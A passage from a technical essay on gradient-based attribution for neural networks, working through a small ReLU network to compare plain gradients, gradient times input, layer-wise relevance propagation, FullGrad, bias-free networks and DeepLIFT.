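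A draw of weights counted as affected if even one mini-batch (a group of images that the network processes together) gave different gradients. With 32-bit arithmetic, 0.0002% of the combinations of weights and mini-batch did so, or one in 500,000. The share was 0.05% with 16 bits and zero with 64 bits. Where the 32-bit gradients differed, the median difference was 25 times as long as the original gradient. Bertoin and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the weights of untrained networks, so the figures don't transfer exactly to input gradients, but in both cases the cause is a sum of exactly zero. For explaining single predictions, the share of combinations is a better guide than the share of draws, and by that measure kinks are a minor concern.

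A unit's sum is more often exactly zero when the data contain exact zeros. For example, a unit without a bias has a sum of zero on an all-black image patch with pixel values of 0, whatever its weights. The gradient then treats the unit as off, although brightening the patch might switch it on. Moving the input a tiny distance in a random direction and recomputing the gradient shows whether this matters. Kakade and Lee's remedy similarly finds which pieces of the function apply just beyond the input in a random direction and differentiates those. Under a technical condition on how the library codes its nonsmooth functions, this gives a valid generalised derivative with at most about six times the computation needed to evaluate the function.

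### Logits and probabilities

Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit changes the result for every prediction. If the small network's output is a logit, the gradient of the probability p is the local coefficients multiplied by p(1 − p), as in logistic regression. At (2, 1) this factor is 0.028, so the gradient is (0.028, 0.085) instead of (1, 3). The signs and the ratio between the covariates are unchanged, so their ranking within this prediction stays the same, but comparisons between predictions change. The input (4, 3) lies in the same region and has the same coefficients, but its logit is 11.5, so its probability gradient is about 2,800 times smaller. A reader who saw only the probability gradients might conclude that neither covariate matters for the second input.

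With more than two classes, even the signs can change. Inside a region, the logit of class c is z_c = w_c·x + b_c, where w_c is its vector of local coefficients. The softmax probability is p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), so

log p_c = z_c − log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Differentiating the last term gives Σₖ exp(zₖ)wₖ / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is Σₖ pₖwₖ. Since the gradient of log p_c is ∇p_c / p_c, it follows that

∇p_c = p_c (w_c − Σₖ pₖwₖ).

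Increasing a covariate raises the probability of a class only if the covariate's coefficient for that class exceeds the average of its coefficients over all classes, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.3 for "coat", 0.6 for "pullover" and 0.1 for "bag", and that one pixel has the coefficients 2, 3 and −1 for these classes. The weighted average is 0.6 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 2.3, so the slope of the coat probability is 0.3 × (2 − 2.3) = −0.09. Brightening the pixel raises the coat logit but lowers the coat probability, because the pullover logit rises faster.

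### What the probabilities leave open

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities, but logit gradients can differ between models that make identical predictions. As seen with the OpenBox coefficients, adding the same numbers to every class's coefficients changes no prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) generalises this by adding the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies each exp(z_c) by exp(g(x)), which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same at every input. But every logit gradient changes by ∇g(x), and g can be any function.

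In the clothing example, subtracting four times the pixel's value from all three logits changes the coefficients from 2, 3 and −1 to −2, −1 and −5. The pixel now appears to count against coats, although the classifier gives the same probabilities as before. The weighted average falls by 4 as well, so the slope of the coat probability is still −0.09. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities and has the same value for both sets of logits. (A yes-or-no classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid has no such freedom, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit.)

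*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner almost regardless of the class. Heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same argument for two models that agree only near one input.

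Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own. This is a little too strong, since the gradient still describes exactly how this network's logit responds, but few users care about a logit for its own sake. If training does not determine the logit gradients, it is also puzzling that they are so orderly in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that exp(z_c) behaves like an unnormalised density of the images in class c, so that the logit gradient points towards more typical members of the class. They trained an 18-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes, with a penalty that pulled this implicit density towards that of the real images. The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. They conjecture that ordinary training has a weaker version of the same effect. If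 they are right, a clean logit map may show what coats look like more than how the network distinguishes coats from pullovers.

One way to remove the arbitrary part is to take the difference between two classes' coefficients, as in the comparison of coats and pullovers above. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, subtract the average over all classes, which turns 2, 3 and −1 into 0.67, 1.67 and −2.33. A third option is the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), which equals (w_c − Σₖ pₖwₖ)/(1 − p_c). For the coat it is −0.3/0.7 = −0.43. The last two methods give the coat opposite signs because increasing the pixel raises the coat's score more than the average class's but less than that of the pullover, the most likely alternative. Unlike the probability gradient, the log-odds gradient doesn't shrink when the probability is near 0 or 1, but it varies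 within a region when there are more than two classes.

### Units of measurement

Most networks for tabular data receive standardised covariates, (x − m)/d, where m is the covariate's mean and d its standard deviation in the training data. Each component of the gradient then gives the change in output per standard deviation of its covariate. Dividing each component by its covariate's d gives the coefficient per original unit. This conversion also changes the intercept, adding −m/d times the gradient component for each covariate.

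Suppose x₂ in the small network is standardised age, with a mean of 54 years and a standard deviation of 9, and x₁ is a standardised blood measurement with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The input (2, 1) is then a 63-year-old with a blood value of 2. In original units the local model is

f = 2 · (blood value) + ⅓ · (age) − 21.5,

which gives 4 + 21 − 21.5 = 3.5, as before. Per standard deviation, age has the larger coefficient, 3 against 1. Per original unit, the blood measurement does, 2 against ⅓. Both rankings are correct, so a table of coefficients is incomplete without its units.

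Adding a constant to a covariate has no such effect. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical because the biases compensate for the shift. Nonlinear transformations are harder to undo. If the network receives the logarithm of a covariate x, with coefficient c, the slope per original unit is c/x, which varies from patient to patient even within one region.

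### Binary and categorical covariates

A derivative describes a small change, but a binary covariate can change only from 0 to 1 or back, and that jump may cross a boundary. Suppose x₁ in the small network is binary and take the input (1, 0.2). Both units are on, the output is 0.1, and the coefficient of x₁ is +1. If that coefficient held for the whole jump, changing x₁ to 0 would lower the output by 1. But at (0, 0.2) both units are off and the output is 0.5, so the change raises the output by 0.4, and even the sign of the coefficient is wrong. Two forward passes, one for each value of x₁, give the correct effect.

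For a covariate with several categories, programmers usually use one-hot coding, with one input per category, of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. A DNA position has four such inputs, for the bases A, C, G and T. Raising the input for C while leaving A at 1 describes no possible sequence. The individual coefficients are also arbitrary. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the four inputs always sum to 1, so adding a constant μ to all four weights of a unit and subtracting μ from its bias changes nothing for any real sequence:

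Σᵢ(wᵢ + μ)xᵢ + (b − μ) = Σᵢwᵢxᵢ + b.

Equivalent networks can have different gradients. If one network's local coefficients for A, C, G and T are 0.5, 1.5, −0.2 and 0.2, an equivalent network could have 10.5, 11.5, 9.8 and 10.2. The difference between C and A is 1 in both networks, and this is the effect of replacing A with C if the replacement stays inside the region. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean weight at each position, which leaves 0, 1, −0.7 and −0.3 for either set of coefficients.

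Some networks instead look up a learned vector for each category code. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) applies such a network to patient records. It describes gradient attribution as undefined for categorical inputs and uses the network's attention weights for them. A derivative does exist if the lookup is rewritten as a one-hot input times a matrix, but it is arbitrary in the way just described.

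### Altered gradients

Several popular methods change the gradient before displaying it. The mildest change is to take absolute values, as saliency maps do. In the small network's region where only h₂ is on, this turns the coefficients (−1, 1) into (1, 1). Lotfian Delouee and colleagues multiply the absolute gradient by the absolute value of the covariate. They use the result only to choose covariates for a decision tree, which then finds the direction of each effect from the data. Losing the sign therefore matters less than it would in an explanation shown to a doctor.

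Guided backpropagation changes the calculation itself. An ordinary backward pass multiplies the signal r by a layer's mask D and then by its weights. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative entry to zero in between, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write out:

ordinary: Wᵀ(Dr)  guided: Wᵀ ReLU(Dr).

At (2, 1), the backward signal that reaches the hidden layer is (2, −1). Guided backpropagation changes it to (2, 0), and multiplying by the weights gives (2, 2) instead of the true coefficients (1, 3). This omits the contribution of h₂, although h₂ is on and lowers the output. At (0, −1), where only h₂ is on, the true coefficients are (−1, 1), but guided backpropagation gives (0, 0).

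Sixt and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights in a large image classifier with random numbers and found that the guided maps stayed identical. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain the prediction. The true gradient, by contrast, contains the last layer's weights as a factor.

### Smooth activation functions

Softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU that gets closer to it as β grows. Srinivas and Fleuret used it with β = 10 because their method needed nonzero second derivatives, and those of a ReLU network are zero inside each linear region. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), so the masks contain values between 0 and 1 instead of only zeros and ones.

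Replacing ReLU with this softplus in the small network hardly changes the gradient at (2, 1), where both sums are far from zero. At (1.1, 1), the sum inside h₂ is only 0.1 and the softplus has slope 0.73 there, so the gradient is (1.27, 2.73), a blend of the coefficients on the two sides of the boundary. With smooth units, the gradient gives only a first-order approximation of the change in output. For an increase of 0.2 in x₁, that approximation is 0.254, but the output actually rises by 0.226 because the slope changes along the way. In the ReLU network, the same step stays inside the region and adds exactly 0.2.

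GELU, another smooth activation function, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The gradient differs from the coefficients because Φ(z) changes with the input, which adds a term to the slope of GELU, making it Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. At (2, 1), treating Φ(z) as a soft mask and multiplying out the layers as before gives the coefficients (1.11, 2.80), while the gradient is (1.09, 3.25). The coefficients still reproduce the output exactly when combined with the matching intercept.

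### Networks that output their own coefficients

The same discrepancy arises in networks designed to explain themselves. Such a network computes a vector θ(x) from the input and predicts f(x) = θ(x)·x. By the product rule,

∂f/∂xⱼ = θⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ.

The sum is zero if θ is constant near the input, as it is inside a region of a ReLU network. If θ varies, the sum can outweigh the coefficient. With one covariate and θ(x) = 3 − x, the coefficient at x = 2 is 1, but f = 3x − x² has a slope of −1 there. Computing θ with ReLU units doesn't fix this, because a piecewise-linear θ times x is generally piecewise quadratic.

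The coefficients aren't unique either. The function f = x₁x₂ equals θ·x for θ = (x₂, 0), for θ = (0, x₁) and for any weighted average of the two. With the first choice, x₂ has a coefficient of zero everywhere, even though setting x₂ to zero would make the output zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, address this during training. They minimise

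classification loss + λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖.

The difference inside the bars equals the extra sum from the product rule, so the penalty pushes θ towards the true gradient. A larger λ enforces closer agreement but reduces predictive performance somewhat. The general version applies θ to a small set of concepts h(x) computed from the covariates. If θ were constant, the gradient of θ·h(x) would be θᵀJ, where J holds the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the covariates, so θᵀJ replaces θ in the penalty. The resulting agreement is approximate, but anyone with access to the model can compute the remaining gap for a given prediction.

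Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that later models often leave out the penalty. One example is the model in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023), where a deep network with GELU units generates a separate linear model for each input. The training loss favours small coefficients but doesn't tie them to the gradient. Kadra and colleagues justify the attribution θᵢxᵢ as the change in output when covariate i becomes zero. Their calculation holds θ fixed, but the network would generate new coefficients for the changed input.

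One experiment gives some evidence that the coefficients hold nearby. On a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, which the full model classified perfectly, the linear model generated for one point correctly classified 84% of the points in the smallest neighbourhood tested and 77% in the largest. This suggests that the linear model is roughly valid locally, but the experiment tests which side of a line the neighbours fall on, not whether the coefficients are the right slopes. Without a check against the gradient, θ(x) is best read as one way of dividing up the output.

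### The conditions and their remedies

| Condition | What breaks when it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The input lies off every boundary | The computed gradient can belong to a neighbouring region or to none | Move the input slightly and recompute |
| The output is a logit | The sigmoid shrinks the coefficients by p(1 − p); the softmax can reverse signs | Differentiate the logit for a yes-or-no outcome |
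| With several classes, the explanation compares classes | A function common to all logits changes every coefficient and no probability | Use differences between logits, or log-odds |
| The units are known | Rankings of covariates depend on the scaling | Divide by the standard deviation to get original units |
| The covariate can change by small amounts | The slope can have the wrong sign for a jump from 0 to 1 | Compare the outputs for the possible values |
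| The backward pass is unmodified | Absolute values lose the sign; guided backpropagation drops negative signals | Use the plain, signed gradient |
| The activation functions have straight pieces | The slopes change with every step away from the input | Treat the gradient as a first-order approximation |
| The coefficients are constant near the input | The gradient of θ(x)·x contains an extra term | Compute ∇f(x) and compare it with θ(x) |

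## What does multiplying the gradient by the input add?

At (2, 1) the small network has the coefficients 1 and 3 and the output 3.5. The coefficients show how the output responds to small changes, but they don't divide the 3.5 between the two covariates. In a regression, the obvious way to divide it is to multiply each coefficient by the covariate's value. Shrikumar and colleagues did the same for neural networks in 2016, giving covariate i the attribution

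xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a piecewise-linear network, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's local coefficient times its value. At (2, 1), where the coefficients are 1 and 3, the attributions are 1·2 = 2 and 3·1 = 3.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input became zero. They compared it with their own method, DeepLIFT, which measures changes from a chosen reference input. The estimate is exact if the coefficients stay the same all the way to zero. Setting x₂ to zero moves the input to (2, 0), which lies in the same region, and the output falls by 3, from 3.5 to 0.5, as estimated. Setting x₁ to zero moves the input to (0, 1) and crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where the coefficient of x₁ changes from 1 to 2, so the output falls by 3 instead of the estimated 2. Setting both covariates to zero also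 lowers the output by 3, although the two attributions add up to 5.

Ancona and colleagues turned this comparison into a test by setting random groups of covariates to zero and checking how well each group's summed attributions predicted the change in output. On film reviews, gradient times input predicted the change almost perfectly for most group sizes, but so did every other method they tried, because the shallow network was nearly linear. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

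Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input can fail on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. With one-hot coding, gradient times input is the gradient for the base present at each position. In the example they plot, it missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT found both. Since the positive class requires both patterns, an attribution that misses GATA leaves out half of the reason for the classification.

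### Sharper pictures

Gradient times input became popular partly because its maps look cleaner than saliency maps. Shrikumar and colleagues report a substantial improvement on small photographs. But the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so some of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness this explains.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*, give a reason to be suspicious of crisp maps from gradient times input. They trained a network with 200 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. Without noise, a method equivalent to gradient times input produced very crisp maps, partly because the black background has the value zero, so it receives no attribution. The maps got worse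 as the noise increased, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. This was a small comparison made by eye, but the explanation follows from the multiplication itself. Noise gives the background pixels nonzero values, so their coefficients show up in the product.

Multiplying by the input can also hide useful information, such as how the network responds to empty parts of an image. For an image of a 4, the gradient map highlighted the gap between the two upright strokes at the top, and filling that gap would turn the 4 into a 9. The pixels in the gap are black, so gradient times input gives them zero, however large their coefficients.

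### The local intercept and the missing 2

As in a regression, the products sum to f(x) minus the local intercept. At (2, 1), this sum is 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5. Completeness against a zero baseline would require a sum of f(x) − f(0) = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The two sums differ by f(0) minus the local intercept, here 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so gradient times input is complete against a zero baseline exactly when the local intercept equals f(0).

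The attributions sum to f(x) − f(0) whenever the zero input lies in the active region or on its edge, because the local model then also gives the output at zero. At (0, −1), for example, only h₂ is on, the coefficients are (−1, 1) and the local intercept is 0.5. The attributions are 0 and −1, and they sum to f(x) − f(0) = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attributions can also have this sum in a region that doesn't touch zero, if the local intercept happens to equal f(0).

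A regression has one intercept for everyone, so leaving it out of an explanation does little harm. In the small network, the intercept is −1.5 when h₁ is on and 0.5 when it is off. The covariates affect the intercept by determining whether h₁ is on, but the products of gradient and input leave out this effect, so two patients in different regions can have the same attributions and different predictions.

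### Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same numbers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output by a calculation that doesn't obviously involve gradients. It starts by assigning the output unit a "relevance" equal to the output itself. It then works backwards, sharing out each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each one added to its weighted sum. Under the version known as the epsilon rule, unit i receives

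rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢaᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢaᵢ + bⱼ is the weighted sum inside unit j, including its bias. The small positive number ε prevents division by values close to zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues both proved in 2016 that in a ReLU network this gives gradient times input, provided that ε is negligible. The proof shows, one layer at a time, that every unit's relevance is its output times the derivative of f with respect to that output:

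rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

For the last hidden layer this is immediate. The output unit's relevance equals its weighted sum, so the two cancel and unit i receives wᵢaᵢ, where wᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to aᵢ. Now suppose the formula holds for some layer. Substituting it into the epsilon rule gives, for a unit in the layer before,

rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

For a ReLU unit, aⱼ/zⱼ equals the slope of ReLU, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂aᵢ, and the formula holds for the earlier layer too. Repeating the step down to the covariates gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues include max-pooling in their proof because only the unit with the largest value passes relevance back, as in backpropagation.

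The bias has to be part of zⱼ, or aⱼ/zⱼ is no longer 1 for a unit that is on. At (2, 1) the output unit of the small network receives 4 from h₁, −1 from h₂ and 0.5 from its bias. Working backwards with and without the biases in the denominators gives:

| Relevance of | Biases in the denominators | Biases left out |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 4.67 |
| h₂ | −1 | −1.17 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0.78 |
| x₂ | 3 | 2.72 |
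| all biases together | −1.5 | none |
| covariates and biases | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the biases included, h₁ passes 4 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and −2 to its own bias, while h₂ passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Each covariate receives its coefficient times its value, and the biases receive the local intercept. Without the biases, the covariates' attributions sum to the full output, but they include the intercept, and x₂ appears 3.5 times as important as x₁ instead of 1.5 times.

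This change is easy to make by accident. For example, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the epsilon rule for units without biases. Anyone who applies that formula unchanged to a network with biases gets the result in the right-hand column.

A large ε also breaks the equality. Nielsen and colleagues explain that it absorbs relevance, leaving only the strongest contributions. In the small network, keeping the biases and setting ε = 1 gives about 1.30 for x₁ and 1.43 for x₂, so the covariates look almost equally important.

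Ancona and colleagues prove that, for other activation functions, the epsilon rule still multiplies the input by something resembling a gradient, but with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. This ratio is 0.76 for tanh at z = 1, where the slope is 0.42, and about 50 for a sigmoid at z = 0.01, where the slope is 0.25. Such large ratios may be why, in their experiments with sigmoid and softplus units, LRP concentrated its attributions on a few input features and gave no meaningful explanation.

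In a ReLU network, LRP's epsilon rule and gradient times input compute the same quantity, so agreement between them is not evidence that the explanation is good. The equivalence doesn't extend to LRP's other rules.

### FullGrad

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue that one score per covariate can't meet two requirements at once. The first is that inputs in the same linear region have the same scores, because the same linear function applies to them. The second is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. A linear function of D covariates has D coefficients and an intercept, and D scores are too few for these D + 1 parameters.

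For example, x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 and x₁ + 3x₂ + 7 have the same gradient, but their outputs at (2, 1) are 3.5 and 12. Multiplying by the input doesn't help, since both give the products 2 and 3. (Strictly, counting parameters only rules out scores that vary continuously with the parameters. One could interleave the digits of the intercept with those of a coefficient and store both in one number, but nobody could read the result.)

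Their solution is to give the biases scores as well. If we multiply all the inputs and all the biases of a ReLU network by the same positive number k, every weighted sum grows by a factor of k, no unit switches, and the output grows by a factor of k too. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₘ bₘ · ∂f/∂bₘ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. In the small network at (2, 1), the bias of h₁ contributes −1·2 = −2, the bias of h₂ contributes 0 and the output bias contributes 0.5. Together with the covariates' 2 and 3, they sum to 3.5. The bias terms are the same amounts that the biases receive under the epsilon rule, and they add up to the local intercept.

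This "full gradient" is exact but long. For the heart-disease network described earlier, it would have 22 entries for the covariates and 97 for the biases. It can also be unhelpful. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and the full gradient assigns the whole output to the bias outside the ReLU. This is correct arithmetic, but the reader doesn't learn that the output is 1 because x is large.

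In a convolutional network, each bias applies at every position in an image, so its contributions form a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these pictures with gradient times input into one map called FullGrad. Before adding the pictures, they take absolute values, rescale each picture to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. The resulting map no longer sums to the output or shows the sign of each contribution, and it omits the biases of fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the constants in batch normalisation as biases, and find that these are often much larger than the ordinary ones.

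FullGrad did well in two tests. Blackening the least salient pixels of photographs changed the output of a 16-layer classifier less when FullGrad chose the pixels than when the other methods did. When the most salient pixels were removed and a smaller classifier was retrained, accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad. It did poorly at choosing which pixels to delete to turn an 8 into a 3, where the sign matters, until the absolute values and the rescaling were removed, which made it worse at the first two tests. These results support FullGrad as a way of finding important regions of an image, but they provide little evidence about the exact decomposition, because the processing discards much of it.

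### Sharing the intercept among the covariates

Another option is to divide the local intercept among the covariates, so that their scores add up to the whole output. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) propose this in *Bias Also Matters*. They start from the same local linear model, observe that most attribution methods overlook its intercept, and find that the intercept contributes non-negligibly to correct predictions.

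Any such division needs a rule, and the local model doesn't provide one. Splitting the small network's −1.5 equally changes the attributions from 2 and 3 to 1.25 and 2.25. Splitting it in proportion to the products gives 1.4 and 2.1. Leaving the biases out of the epsilon rule is equivalent to assigning −1.22 to x₁ and −0.28 to x₂, which gives 0.78 and 2.72. All three pairs sum to 3.5.

A rule that traces the intercept back through the hidden units has a basis in the network's structure. For instance, the −2 from h₁ comes from a unit that adds x₁ and x₂ with equal weights. But two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden units, so such a rule can give them different attributions, whereas gradient times input gives them the same ones away from region boundaries. An explanation of a single prediction can avoid dividing the intercept arbitrarily among the inputs by listing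 it separately, as a regression table does: 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5.

### Networks without biases

A third possibility is to build networks that have no local intercept. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) does this by removing the bias from every layer. Multiplying the input of such a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by the same number, so no unit turns on or off as the input shrinks towards zero. The active region therefore extends to zero, where the output is 0, so the local intercept is also 0.

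In a piecewise-linear network without biases, the products of gradient and input sum to the output. They also equal the result of integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the input minus the baseline. Without biases, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so the average equals the gradient at the input. One backward pass can therefore replace the 20 to 300 gradient calculations that integrated gradients normally takes.

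If we remove the biases from the small network, the coefficients at (2, 1) are still (1, 3) and the attributions are still 2 and 3, but the output changes from 3.5 to 5. The attributions now sum to the output because we changed the model, so we need to know how much worse the new model is. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

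| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet's error rate rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, almost a fifth more mistakes. The last two columns show that gradient times input is a very poor approximation of integrated gradients in ordinary networks, which have biases. The small differences in the networks without biases come from computing the integral numerically.

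They also tested the effect of the multiplication on AlexNet without biases. They gradually blurred the pixels that a method ranked as least important and recorded how high the logit of the correct class stayed. The logit averaged 7.38 for gradient times input, 3.87 for the gradient alone and 3.81 for a random ranking. Blurring removes what a pixel contributes, so this test suits a method that estimates contributions. On one of the other three measures, the gradient alone did slightly better than gradient times input.

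In a second application, the network predicted from medical survey data whether a person would be alive ten years later. Removing the biases barely affected its performance, perhaps partly because of how the data were coded. Hesse and colleagues describe the 118 inputs as one-hot encoded. If each variable has one input per category, its inputs always sum to 1, so the weights can replace a bias, as in the DNA example in the previous section.

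The restriction is more serious with standardised covariates. The zero input is then the average patient, and a yes-or-no network without biases always gives this patient a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, however rare the disease. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed output can be a problem and advise checking whether a given model can do without its biases. Removing the biases has a benefit for images. Lowering a photograph's contrast multiplies all the inputs by the same number, which doesn't change how a network without biases ranks the classes. AlexNet without biases kept its accuracy at low contrast, while the ordinary version became much less accurate.

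### Where zero lies

The most basic objection to gradient times input is that the product depends on where a covariate's scale has its zero. For the 63-year-old in the previous section, age contributes 3 and the blood value 2 when the covariates are standardised, but 21 and 4 in the original units. Age's contribution goes from one and a half times that of the blood value to more than five times, even though the patient, the model's predictions and the meaning of the covariates are the same.

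The same happens with the two equivalent digit classifiers in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Their gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives zero to every black pixel in the network where black is 0 and to every white pixel in the one where white is 0. Nielsen and colleagues list insensitivity to such shifts as a requirement for attribution methods, which the gradient meets but the product does not.

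The usual reply is that a contribution always compares the prediction with some alternative. The 3 is the contribution of being 63 rather than 54, the average age, and the 21 is the contribution of being 63 rather than newborn. The product becomes independent of the scale's zero if we name the alternative x′ and write the attribution as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

With a baseline of 54 years, age contributes 3 in either coding. If no one specifies a baseline, the baseline is whatever age the coding represents as zero.

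This reply seems right to me only in part, because some baselines are much better than others.

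## What do DeepLIFT and integrated gradients measure instead?

A better baseline can't rescue gradient times input when the gradient is zero, because the product is then zero for every baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues base their main objection to gradients on this. Their example is a network with a single ReLU unit, and the function

f = 0.1 + 0.2 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

reproduces its numbers. At the baseline (0, 0), the unit has the value 2 and the output is 0.5. At (−1, −1), the sum inside the unit is −1, so the unit is off and the output is 0.1. Between them, the two covariates have lowered the output by 0.4, yet both partial derivatives at (−1, −1) are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that a ReLU unit can carry information even when it is off. They see a similar problem in sigmoid and tanh units, which are almost flat at very high and very low inputs.

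Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Their toy function, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), has a zero gradient at (0, 0), although its output at (2.1, 0) is 0.1.

Both calculations are right, but neither shows that the gradient is wrong. In the first example, raising either covariate by 0.1 leaves the output at 0.1. To switch the unit on, x₁ would have to rise by more than 1, or x₂ by more than 0.5. In the second example, Pramanik and colleagues call the move to (2.1, 0) a small displacement, but the output doesn't change until x₁ passes 2. A coefficient of zero correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it doesn't mean that the covariate had no part in the prediction.

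DeepLIFT and integrated gradients measure contribution rather than sensitivity. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) groups the two with methods that divide up the difference in output between the input and a baseline. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can give a covariate credit for the 0.4 in the first example because they also account for the network's behavior away from the input.

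### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much every unit changes between the two. It then works backwards through the network with "multipliers", each of which is a change in output divided by a change in input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is its weight. For a ReLU unit with the sum z and the value h = ReLU(z), the multiplier is

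m = (h − h′) / (z − z′),

where h′ and z′ are the values at the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje named this the rescale rule in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which revised the method. As in backpropagation, DeepLIFT multiplies along each path from a covariate to the output and adds up the paths. The attribution is the resulting multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the covariate's distance from its baseline value.

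In the example with the zero gradient, z falls from 2 to −1 and h falls from 2 to 0, so the multiplier is 2/3. Multiplying by the weights gives multipliers of 0.2 · 2/3 · 1 = 0.133 for x₁ and 0.2 · 2/3 · 2 = 0.267 for x₂. Both covariates are 1 below their baseline values, so the attributions are −0.133 and −0.267, which sum to the missing −0.4.

For a ReLU unit, the multiplier is the share of the change in z that takes place above zero. In the small network from the earlier sections, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 1) takes the sum inside h₁ from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum inside h₂ goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Combining these with the weights gives

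x₁: 2 · 2/3 · 1 − 1 · 1 · 1 = 1/3

x₂: 2 · 2/3 · 1 − 1 · 1 · (−1) = 7/3

and multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives attributions of 0.67 and 2.33. They sum to 3, which is the output at (2, 1) minus the output at (0, 0). Gradient times input gave 2 and 3 for the same prediction.

Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the rescale rule equals the input's difference from the baseline times a modified gradient. The backward pass that computes this gradient differs from the ordinary one only in the slope it uses for each activation function. The ordinary pass uses the function's own slope, which is 0 or 1, and the modified pass uses m, the change in the function's output from its baseline value divided by the change in its input. A programmer can therefore implement DeepLIFT by overriding one derivative in a library such as TensorFlow.

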